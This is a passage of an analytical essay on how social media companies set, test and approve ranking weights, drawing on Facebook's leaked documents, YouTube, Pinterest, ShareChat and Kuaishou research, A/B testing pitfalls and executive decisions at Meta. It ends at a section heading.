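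Companies keep reconsidering weights as specific as these. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal documents that include a discussion of whether stickers in comments should count for less.

Facebook's spokesperson Dani Lever told Merrill and Oremus that the company keeps working to understand what gives people negative experiences and to show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said Facebook has an integrity team because people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, defended MSI as the product of well-being research and denied that one platform's ranking could explain polarisation across a society. That denial may well be right, but it doesn't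 address the much smaller claim made by employees who questioned the emoji weight, which was about which posts the weight pushed up the feed.

Some commentators thought the reporting was misleading. In *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, Wolfe (2021) objected that "love" also counted five times as much as a like and that people used it far more often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million for "angry". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same point and added that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest.

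The arithmetic partly supports them. With 63 billion likes a week and five points per emoji, anger contributed less than 2% of the combined points from likes, love and anger. But a ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of posts. A post with a predicted 5% chance of a like and 4% chance of an angry reaction scores 0.25 when anger is worth five likes and 0.05 when anger is worth nothing. A post with a 15% chance of a like and no chance of any other reaction scores 0.15 in both cases, so the weight given to anger alone determines which post ranks higher.

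The rarity of a user action can justify giving it a large weight, but it doesn't show whether that weight should be positive. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, even though the system would then show them more of the same.

Wolfe's better argument is that some anger is justified, for instance at a video of police abuse. Facebook employees had made a similar point in their own debate, and one said that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Giving angry reactions a weight of zero is fairly mild, since a post about police abuse can still rise through comments and shares, but a negative weight would be much harder to defend.

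### Scores too high to demote

Facebook relied on demotions to hold back harmful posts that the weights had pushed up. In 2019 a data scientist there found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. A demotion might halve a post's score, which is enough when competing posts have similar scores, but a post cut from a billion to 500 million stays at the top. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

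According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a 2021 summary of the reporting, demotions removed between 50% and 90% of a score. Reducing a score of a billion to 300 would take seven successive cuts of 90%, or 22 cuts of 50%. No plausible change to the size of the penalty would have solved the problem. The company needed a ceiling on scores, or a rule that moved harmful posts down the list regardless of their scores.

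A weighted sum of probabilities can't produce such numbers by itself, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed the sum of the positive weights. Something else in the formula must have raised the scores, perhaps several multipliers applied together or predictions of how many interactions a post would prompt, but the published accounts don't specify what it was.

To encourage live video, Facebook weighted it up to 600 times as heavily as other posts. According to an internal document, this helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos." A video with the full boost would still have a 60-fold advantage after a 90% demotion. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60. It did not answer Merrill and Oremus's questions about the live-video weights. In its memo to staff, the company said that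 a related emergency measure, which limited live videos that might concern the election, had also held back a lot of entirely normal content.

The case for setting weights by judgement is that it is quick, a short list of weights is easy to read, and people can consider things missing from the data, such as how publishers will react. Anyone with access to the code can see the weights, but the reasons behind them soon become unclear. By 2019 the weight on an emoji reflected an assumption about emotional strength, a push for a new feature and a reluctance to rank emotions. Employees who wanted to change the weight had to argue about all three.

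### Fitting the weights to a later result

Fitting weights to data replaces some of this argument with evidence about what happens to users later. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, used to look for the weights whose combined score correlated best with whether people kept using the app. It then adjusted those weights by hand over many rounds of live tests. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues found this effective but slow because there are so many possible combinations (*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, 2024). Their system predicts nine actions, including likes, shares and the end of a session.

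They instead gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks and recorded what each person did. To estimate how a new set of weights would perform, they averaged the users' results, giving more influence to those whose random weights happened to be close to the new set:

**estimate = sum of (c × result) / sum of c**

Here *c* is large for users whose weights resemble the candidate set, with a correction for how often the random draw produced such weights. The software then subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each candidate's estimate and chose the candidate with the highest result. Without the margin, it would tend to pick a candidate whose estimate was high by chance, since the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

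Retention was too noisy a target, even with millions of users. The range of uncertainty extended to a 300% increase, which no change to a ranking could produce. Jeunen and colleagues therefore switched to a "learnt reward", a measure built from past A/B tests to detect changes in the long-term goal more reliably. Weights fitted to this measure raised it in a two-week test on 6.4 million users. On a second short-video platform, weights fitted the same way also increased retention and time spent.

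Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, looks for behaviour that predicts a lasting return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring a subject in depth were good signs. Clicking on Pins and dipping into many subjects no longer looked like good signs once the team compared each person's behaviour with their own recent habits and adjusted for how much they had been shown.

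The team added predictions of the promising behaviour to the ranking score and used software to search for weights that improved retention-related measures without changing immediate engagement. It also gave a negative weight to "shallow closeups", where someone opens a Pin and leaves it within a second without doing anything else. The first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but over a longer period retention and engagement got worse among less active users, for whom a very short look seems to mean something different. The team lowered the limit for these users to half a second and searched for the weights again. In a month-long test, time in the app rose by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer Pins, and the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both more and less active users.

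Fitting weights to data can reveal a wrong guess about likes or closeups. But the results look like discoveries, which makes it easy to miss that choosing the goal was a value judgment. If quarrelling brings people back, weights fitted to retention will reward quarrels even if nobody decided that they should. Retention is also a limited proxy for benefit, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows, and ShareChat's software optimized only a proxy for retention. Facebook's 2017 experiments were also a kind of fitting, with further posting as the goal, and the resulting scale was unsurprisingly good at getting people to post and comment.

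### Noisy signals and signals people can game

Suppose a company does know how well each signal reflects what users value. It might seem that the most faithful signal should get the largest weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg show that this is wrong if the system predicts that signal badly. In their model, a feed ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. A signal's value-faithfulness is the average gap between its predictions for the better item and for the worse one. If the errors in different signals are independent, the weights most likely to put the better item first follow a simple rule:

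**weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction**

If a predicted survey answer has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.12, and a predicted like has 0.3 and 0.03, the ratios of faithfulness to variance are 5 for the survey answer and 10 for the like. The like gets twice the weight, although it is half as faithful, because its variance is a quarter as large.

The rule also helps show how an action's rarity should affect its weight. If all of a signal's predictions were a thousand times smaller, its value-faithfulness would shrink a thousandfold and its variance a millionfold, so its weight would have to be a thousand times larger. This is a good reason to give reports, which are rare, a large weight. But models have fewer examples of rare actions to learn from, and any extra error that results is a reason to lower the weight.

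Milli and colleagues tried the rule on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They chose the "love" reaction as their measure of value and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They used each month's data from 2017 to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. These weights put more valued links at the top than either Facebook's five-to-one scale or weights based on faithfulness alone. They also promoted less misinformation and better-quality websites, although the rule was not designed to do either.

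The test is encouraging but artificial. Everyone got the same ranking, nobody browsed it, and publishers had no chance to adapt. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, so its own engineers might find different variances. The rule also gave "wow" and "love" the two largest weights, although Facebook's staff had found "wow" more common on toxic posts and misinformation.

The model also covers gaming by producers. Some actions are harder to manipulate than others, and each producer puts effort into an action in proportion to its weight divided by that difficulty. A one-character comment worth 15 likes is an obvious target because it is very easy to obtain. The best weights for producers as a group favour signals that are hard to manipulate, because producers then waste less effort.

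More surprisingly, the weights that are best for users don't depend on gaming, because both producers game equally and the order stays the same. This result assumes that producers face equal costs and that gaming leaves the value of the content unchanged, which is hard to believe of Facebook after 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party's social media team told the company that the new ranking had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone, and the figure is the team's estimate. If it is roughly right, the incentive changed the posts available to users, and rival parties doing the same would have made the effect worse instead of cancelling it out. A company that expects this should give easily gamed signals less weight for the users' sake too.

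### Guardrails and the price they set

Weights that suit one version of a system may not suit the next. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, 2024) reports that YouTube added secondary goals to the main one with fixed weights, and often had to search for new weights. For example, adding a feature to a prediction model can lower a measure that nobody meant to change.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe the method that YouTube now uses for several secondary measures, Automated Constraint Targeting. Engineers specify a minimum level for each measure, and the software looks for the smallest adjustments to the ranking that satisfy all of them:

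**minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary measure i**

Each *w* is the weight on one secondary goal, *Sᵢ(w)* is the level that measure *i* reaches with those weights, and *εᵢ* is its minimum. With every *w* at zero the ranking stays as it was, so the smallest weights that pass are meant to disturb it least. The software finds them as follows:

1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two videos at random from the candidates, shows them in prominent positions and records how people respond. Ordinary viewing data would be skewed towards videos that the existing ranking already favours.
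2. The software calculates how the version under test would score both videos with a trial set of weights. The video with the higher score wins the pair.
3. It averages the secondary measure over the winners. If the measure is likes per video shown, the estimate is the share of winning videos that people liked.
4. It repeats this for a grid of possible weights, discards those that miss a minimum, and keeps the smallest of the rest.
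5. It puts the resulting formula into use and starts again, for example every day. Every experimental version gets its own weights, so that engineers can compare versions that all meet the same minimums.

The full method can tune related weights together, but in practice YouTube tunes them one at a time, which takes fewer resources. Reversing the tuning order for two measures gave the same weight for the first of them.

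To test the method, Chang and colleagues used a model that they knew would sharply reduce one secondary measure, which they describe only as a property of videos. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weights. A second measure, which affects how different formats rank, rose by 0.39% with a fixed weight and barely moved with the automatic weights. The improvement on the first measure is large, but 2.25% is still nearly three times the movement that routine retraining causes. Across 100 earlier A/B tests, the estimates for that measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes. This means the two tend to rise and fall together, but the estimates could still be wrong about the level, which a minimum depends on.

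Setting a minimum implies a weight. Suppose a video service wants to satisfy viewers while giving new creators a minimum share of the recommendations. It compares five pairs of videos, each with one from a new creator and one from an established creator. The established creator's video has the higher predicted satisfaction in every pair, by 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The service can add a bonus to the new creator's score, and it recommends the video with the higher score in each pair.

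| Minimum share for new creators | Bonus needed | Total satisfaction given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | just over 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40% | just over 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 60% | just over 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 80% | just over 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100% | just over 0.20 | 0.38 |

A service that sets the minimum at 60% will give up 0.05 of predicted satisfaction for one more recommendation of a new creator, but not 0.10. The minimum therefore sets a rate of exchange between the two goals, whether or not anyone at the company has worked it out. Raising the minimum from 60% to 80% doubles that rate.

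A fixed weight and a guardrail respond differently when the system changes. If a new model doubled all five gaps, a fixed bonus of 0.051 would let the new creators' share fall from 60% to 40%. A guardrail would keep the share at 60% and raise the bonus to just over 0.10. A guardrail works like a cap on pollution, which fixes the quantity and lets the price move, while a fixed weight works like a pollution tax. A guardrail makes most sense when something has to stay above a certain level, almost regardless of the harm to other goals. For a less essential goal, it can do a lot of that harm without anyone noticing.

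Guardrails also treat every value above the minimum as equally good. When a measure already meets its threshold, YouTube's method sets that measure's weight to zero, so the system is not optimized to improve it further. If engineers set the threshold for a safety measure at today's level, the system will be optimized to keep harm from increasing but not to reduce it.

A minimum is easier to discuss than a weight, because people outside engineering can argue about whether new creators should get at least 60% of recommendations, whereas few could say whether the bonus should be 0.05. However, choosing the minimums is now the value judgement, and Chang and colleagues take them as given, without saying who at YouTube sets them or on what grounds. A team that works this way should record the weight each minimum implies, so that the people who agreed to the minimum can see if that weight doubles.

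## Testing a change before launch

Large platforms test far more changes than their executives could discuss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year for a platform with over 10 million monthly users. The paper came out of a workshop for 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Their shared problem was that a typical test lasts between three days and three months, but companies care most about what happens over quarters and years.

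### From a hypothesis to a table of results

A hypothetical app has 100 million daily users, who on average open it five times and see 100 posts a day. One post in a thousand is harassing. The integrity team proposes doubling the negative weight on predicted harassment, and expects people to see less harassment without visiting much less often.

Cunningham (2023) explains in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation* that companies mostly use experiments to confirm what their staff already suspect, because there are trillions of possible settings. This test will compare the doubled weight with the current one, so it won't show whether tripling the weight would have been better.

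Software assigns 2 million randomly chosen accounts to the new weight and another 2 million to the old one. Everything else has to be the same for both groups, including the age of the prediction models. Chang and colleagues report that routine retraining alone typically moves one of YouTube's secondary measures by 0.8%, more than many of the effects companies look for.

Before the test starts, the team writes down its main measure, the number of harassing posts people see. It also writes down a guardrail that sessions (visits to the app) must not fall by more than 0.4%. It needs to do this in advance because a results table may have 20 rows, and about one of them would show a "significant" difference by luck even if the change did nothing. The team should also count harassing posts with a different classifier from the one used in ranking. Otherwise, harassment that the ranking classifier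 misses would be neither penalised nor counted.

After two weeks the team has these results:

| Measure | Old weight | New weight | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per person per day | 5.000 | 4.985 | −0.3% | −0.5% to −0.1% |
| Harassing posts seen per person per day | 0.100 | 0.092 | −8% | −10% to −6% |
| Comments written per person per day | 0.500 | 0.497 | −0.6% | −1.0% to −0.2% |
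| Surveyed people satisfied with the app | 71.0% | 71.1% | +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.6% |
| People reporting a threat of violence, total | 20 | 10 | −50% | −77% to +7% |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. At the launch review, the company uses the table to decide whether to give everyone the new weight. If it does, it may keep a small comparison group, called a holdout, on the old version for another six to twelve months. The holdout often goes without everything the team launches in that time, so comparing it with other users measures the combined effect of those changes and can't isolate the effect of one weight.

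### What the table leaves undecided

It is unclear whether the change passed, because the estimated fall in sessions is within the 0.4% limit but the uncertainty interval extends beyond it. The team's plan should have specified whether the estimate or the whole interval had to meet the limit, since this launch would be blocked if the whole interval had to.

The percentages also don't show how many visits the company would lose for each view of a harassing post it prevents. Across the whole app, 0.3% of sessions is 1.5 million visits a day, and 8% of harassing views is 800,000, so the company would lose about 1.9 visits for each view prevented. If harassment were ten times rarer, the same percentages would mean losing 19. Someone has to decide whether either loss is acceptable, and running the test for longer would not answer that.

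An average doesn't show who gained or lost, either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change could mean a 1% change for everyone or a 10% change for a tenth of users. The 8% could be a small improvement for many people or a large one for a few frequent targets. Some of the missing visits might be from people who no longer check the app every ten minutes during a quarrel, and others from people who found the feed dull.

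Ranking engineers would take a 0.3% fall in sessions seriously. *UniFormer* (2026) reports that an entirely new ranking model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, raised time in the app by 0.26% on one version and 0.10% on another. Time and sessions are different measures, but an engineer could reasonably feel that the integrity team was asking to give up the gains from a new model.

### Effects that take months

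For most changes, a short test correctly shows whether the long-term effect will be positive or negative. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The size of an effect can change over time. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. At that rate, only about 28% of the effect would appear within two weeks, so a 0.3% fall in daily users at that point would grow to about 1.1%. Other effects shrink, as at Pinterest, where notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

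The evidence on reversals is also skewed, because companies usually stop tests that start badly. If a change reduces visits in the first two weeks but would have restored them by the sixth month, the company may never find out. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies therefore have more long-run data on changes that looked good early. Short tests also over-represent very active users and leave out anyone who didn't open the app during the test.

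Companies try to use early measures to predict later ones, but this can fail once teams start trying to raise the early measure. For example, people who are active after 7 days may tend to be active after 60. If a team sent everyone a notification on day 7, the early measure would rise, but there would be no reason to expect more people to be active on day 60.

### Effects on people outside the test

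On a social network, one person's version of the feed affects other people, but a user-level test assumes it doesn't. In the invented test, people with the new weight wrote 0.6% fewer comments. If friendships are spread evenly, about 98% of the friends who would have received those comments were outside the new-weight group. Any fall in those friends' visits would not appear in the table, but after a full launch everyone would receive fewer comments. Companies can instead give whole groups of friends or whole countries the same version, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the result is less precise.

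Creators have little reason to respond to a small test. Suppose the new weight halves a harassing post's audience among the 2% of users in the test. The author loses about 1% of their total audience and is unlikely to notice. After a full launch, the author would lose half, and might tone the posts down, learn to evade the classifier or leave. The 8% could therefore be too low or too high as a forecast.

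*More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a blog post by a former employee of an unnamed social media company, describes how this problem affected a test that switched ranking off for a few users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time in the app and scrolled past more posts, and the internal report concluded that ranking was good for people. But publishers had spent years posting as much as they liked, knowing that the algorithm would pick out the best. The test turned off ranking while the large volume of posts remained, whereas a service that had never ranked its feed might not have had so much mediocre material.

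Some harms are too rare for a test to measure. In the invented test, the number of people reporting threats fell from 20 to 10, which would be a major improvement if it were real, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the change had no effect. Harm to a small group can also disappear in an average. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the ranking and a group held out from it for six months. A survey of that size, split evenly between the two groups, could detect an average change of about 0.02 standard deviations. If 1% of users had become worse off by half a standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.005 standard deviations, a quarter of what the survey could detect.

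Randomly splitting users into two groups won't reveal harm to people who don't use the service, because they are in neither group. A false rumour can ruin a shopkeeper who has no account, and a scam that takes one user's savings also harms the user's family. One Polish party's team told Facebook about a shift to negative posts. If that shift was real, it affected the politics of every Polish voter, including those who never opened the app.

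### Whether quality costs engagement

Several former platform employees think the conflict between safety and growth in launch reviews is often only short-term. In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), Cunningham, a former data scientist at social media companies, argues that executives care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, and would give up a good deal of it to retain users. The most clickable posts are often disappointing, so demoting them can reduce clicks now but bring more people back later. Arcamona and colleagues likewise argue that a platform can't last on engagement alone.

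Three company experiments support this view. Sigerson and colleagues describe all three:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking | After a month, most measures of activity are up, including views of posts by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity is lower |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, it is higher than in the holdout |
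| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than in the control group |

In the first experiment, most of the effect came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages crammed with ads. After a month, the penalties were reducing activity, so a team rewarded for monthly growth would have had a reason to remove them. The long holdout showed that they helped keep users.

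Notifications are meant to bring people back to the app, and in the notification experiment, sending fewer did reduce use at first. A two-week test would therefore have counted against the idea. Facebook's analysts later credited the policy with raising both satisfaction and use of the app. In a separate project, Meta (2022) reported sending far fewer Instagram notifications with no decline in engagement, by choosing those most likely to change what the recipient did.

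These results show that a short-term loss can become a long-term gain, but not that it usually does. Participants at the workshop thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. They agreed that reversals are more likely when a company changes its quality signals. The notification result also may not apply to feeds. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a rule for predicting long-term effects learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests.

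Cunningham himself makes an exception for "sensitive" content, which includes abuse, hate speech, nudity and fiercely partisan politics. He says that reducing it often hurts retention, because people often keep coming back for it. He bases this largely on his own experience, and he finds the results of the one outside study he cites odd. If he is right, the invented team should not expect its missing visits to return, because harassment counts as sensitive content rather than clickbait. He also puts the usual effect of sensitive content on retention at around 0.1% or less, so a lasting loss of 0.3% would be unusually large.

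The evidence for a short-term conflict is better. A former employee of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter wrote on the blog of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, that the Facebook tests with the largest gains in meaningful social interactions regularly gave the biggest boost to low-quality content. Surge AI has an interest in this claim because it sells human ratings as an alternative, but the claim fits what other insiders have reported.

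### "Is Ranking Good?"

Facebook employees also asked whether the feed should be ranked at all. A presentation dated 6 May 2018 was titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook." According to Cameron and colleagues, the author called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off.

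The author nevertheless thought that ranking had made friendships on Facebook worse, because accepting a friend request has almost no downside once an algorithm hides the posts of people you don't care about. A friend becomes someone who might one day post something interesting, people share less about their own lives, and bad content spreads further through their longer lists of friends. Other employees disagreed in the comments. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes a warning from an internal note, apparently the same document, that "ranking-by-engagement runs the risk of favoring the problematic."

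If the argument about friendship is right, it weakens the evidence from tests that switch ranking off. People in these tests see an unfiltered feed from friends they added while ranking was filtering their feed. If the feed had always been unranked, they might have added fewer friends and liked the unranked feed better.

The losses in these tests are nevertheless real. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed that a Facebook researcher all but turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, but they scrolled for longer and Facebook earned more from ads, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test, possibly the same one, in which time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling. If it was the same test,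 people may have spent more time in the feed but less elsewhere in the app.

Longer tests have found effects in the same direction. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham estimates that, across platforms, people with ranked feeds spend at least 10% more time on the service in the long run, and that ranking raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9%.

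However, unranked feeds are a poor test of whether quality and engagement conflict, because removing the ranking also removes the terms that favor quality. The rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in Twitter's chronological group than among other users. These experiments are good evidence that people use an unranked feed less, but they don't show that a company must accept worse posts to keep its users. That depends on the weights inside a ranked feed.

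### Recent tests that also ask people

Some companies now publish survey results alongside engagement figures from the same tests. Li, He and colleagues trained Kuaishou's ranking on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and tested it for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two settings (*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, 2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a test on over 10 million people that used a question about how well a video matched their interests.

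| Result | Kuaishou, two settings | Facebook Reels |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Time in app +0.40% and +0.34% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Favourable answers | +0.93% and +0.53% | +5.4% |
| Unfavourable answers | −0.65% and −1.13% | −6.84% |
| Other | Seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both | Rule violations −0.34% |

Engagement and survey answers improved together in both companies' tests, which suggests that improving one does not always worsen the other. But both companies judged the new ranking with the same kind of survey question they had trained it on, so the better answers are unsurprising.

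Kuaishou's survey also misses some of the people most likely to be unhappy, such as a viewer who swipes away in disgust after three seconds. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. It is shown on only about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so the survey gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

Neither company's question measures well-being. Someone may be satisfied with every video in a session and still regret the session later, and a video can match an interest that the person would rather not have. The word "satisfaction" also needs checking, because it can refer to behavior alone. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which describes another seven-day test on a short-video platform, lists "user satisfaction metrics" that cover only retention, viewing and actions such as likes and comments.

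A week is too short to reveal a reversal like the one that followed Facebook's removal of its clickbait penalty, and Meta's post doesn't give the length of its test. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms run holdouts for 12 months or more, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. When a change protects people, though, a holdout leaves some users without that protection. If the invented app kept 2 million users on the old weight for a year, they would together see about 16,000 more harassing posts a day than with the new one.

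## Who approves the trade-off

In the invented test, the heavier harassment penalty would lose the company about 1.9 visits for each view of a harassing post it prevented. Someone has to accept or refuse that trade-off. Facebook has acknowledged that such decisions depend on the people making them. "People have values and those values are reflected in how we make decisions," Mosseri told reporters when he managed News Feed, according to Fortune's *Facebook Offers a Rare Peek at How It Ranks Content* (2016). He said the feed put friends and family first, informative posts second and entertaining ones third.

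Refused proposals are better evidence of who actually makes a decision than job titles, which show who may make it. The fullest record of refusals comes from Meta, through leaked documents and the 2026 trials. At X, the owner has announced ranking changes himself.

### The usual chain

On a large platform, the ranking team usually proposes a change and tests it. Integrity and policy staff comment on the results, the head of the product decides, and any dispute they can't settle goes to the chief executive.

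Meta says that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "oversees all functions" of the app, including engineering and product, according to Good Morning America's *Instagram head testifies in landmark trial on social media, kids* (2026). In 2020 John Hegeman oversaw Facebook's News Feed and Guy Rosen oversaw its integrity division, so the staff who proposed demoting posts and the staff who ran the feed had different bosses. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company had a framework called "Better Decisions" for the tensions that arise in "virtually every product decision", as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

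One dispute can be followed up this chain through emails that lawyers showed a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. It concerned Instagram's beauty filters, which change the look of a person's nose or lips, but one of the options was a ranking decision: to allow the filters and stop recommending them. Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) gives the positions:

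- Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, wanted to make a temporary ban on the filters permanent.
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, found the research compelling but doubted that there was enough data on harm. He suggested that Zuckerberg might want to review the plan.
- Hegeman thought the approach focused too much on the United States and could make the company less competitive in Asia.
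- Mosseri generally agreed with Hegeman. He backed an option that lifted the ban but kept the most extreme filters out of recommendations.

Zuckerberg lifted a ban on certain Instagram filters, though Instagram still prohibits filters that promote plastic surgery. In a deposition recorded in 2025, he said the examples people gave him had not convinced him that the banned filters were clearly harmful (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

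Each executive raised a new consideration, and any one of them could have stopped Gould Stewart's plan. Anyone proposing a restriction generally faces this disadvantage, because a company can usually leave a product as it is without anyone's approval.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director and now a prominent critic of Meta, described the company as one where product changes happened only if Zuckerberg ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he testified in August 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). This can't be literally true, because no chief executive could order thousands of experiments a year. More plausibly, Zuckerberg settles the disputed cases, and staff learn from them which proposals are worth making.

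### Facebook's reshare boost

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed showing people fewer "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Data scientists on the integrity team later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Downstream MSI raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on the post or share it. A rumour could therefore appear near the top of a viewer's feed because it was likely to start arguments elsewhere, even if that viewer had no wish to reply.

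In early tests, weakening this boost for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then gave Zuckerberg a proposal to extend the change to other subjects. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues that April. She added that he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

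This is Stepanov's account of the meeting, not a transcript, but she wrote it at the time for colleagues who had to act on it. The condition she recorded is a guardrail with no numerical threshold, since the quoted words don't define "material". It also protected the measure that the proposal called into question. Downstream MSI was meant to encourage comments and shares, so removing it would probably reduce them. A test could measure the loss, but the rule left little room to argue that some of the lost comments were not worth having.

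In August 2021, Facebook said publicly that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking in News Feed, said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Asked about the separate idea of demoting deep reshares, Osborne said the company did so only in rare cases because the method treats all content equally and so also affects harmless speech, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*.

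Osborne's objection is reasonable, because a missing-child appeal can also travel down a long chain of reshares. But Stepanov's memo gives a different reason. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, gave reporters a third explanation, that reshares increase the amount of content in the system and that Facebook was unwilling to give up this "crutch".

### "Bad for the world"

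In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to get the answer "bad", so a team trained a model to predict that answer and demoted the posts it picked out. Roose and colleagues describe two versions of the demotion:

| Version | Effect on objectionable posts | Effect on use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demotion | Reduced their visibility | People opened Facebook less often | The team tried another approach |
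| Weaker demotion of a larger set of posts | Left more of them in feeds than the first version | No reduction in sessions or time spent | Approved |

An internal summary described the first results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Outsiders don't know the size of either effect, so they can't work out how many visits Facebook would have lost for each bad post removed, though they could in the invented test. They can tell that the company chose the version with no detectable loss of visits. Roose and colleagues don't name the person who approved it.

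Osborne replied that no change to News Feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the employees who had spoken to the newspaper had no power to make decisions. Neither point contradicts the summary. The measure that fell was sessions, not time spent, and a fall in sessions can be decisive even when the company considers other factors. Most people who run experiments probably have no power to make decisions either, which is a reason to give the written summary more weight than anonymous employees' opinions about motives.

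The survey was open to challenge, since someone may think a post is bad for the world because it is false or because it accurately reports a massacre. A company that distrusts the label could reasonably prefer a gentle demotion, but the reason stated in the summary for trying a different approach was the fall in sessions.

### A weight that rose in days

Shortly after the November 2020 US presidential election, employees told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading fast. They proposed an emergency increase in the weight of Facebook's "news ecosystem quality" scores, secret ratings of publishers based on signals about their journalism. These scores normally had little influence on the feed. Zuckerberg agreed to the increase, according to three people who spoke to Roose and colleagues.

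CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible. At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", and Hegeman said the company would study the experiments even if it reversed them.

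This is the clearest case of one person approving a new weight for the whole feed, and the change took only days. It also shows that no technical obstacle had kept the weight low. Whether Facebook should have kept the change is harder to say. Keeping it would have given established publishers, including the newspaper that broke the story, a lasting advantage based on a rating that nobody outside the company could inspect. It was also unclear how the change would affect the time people spent on Facebook.

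### Objections from policy staff

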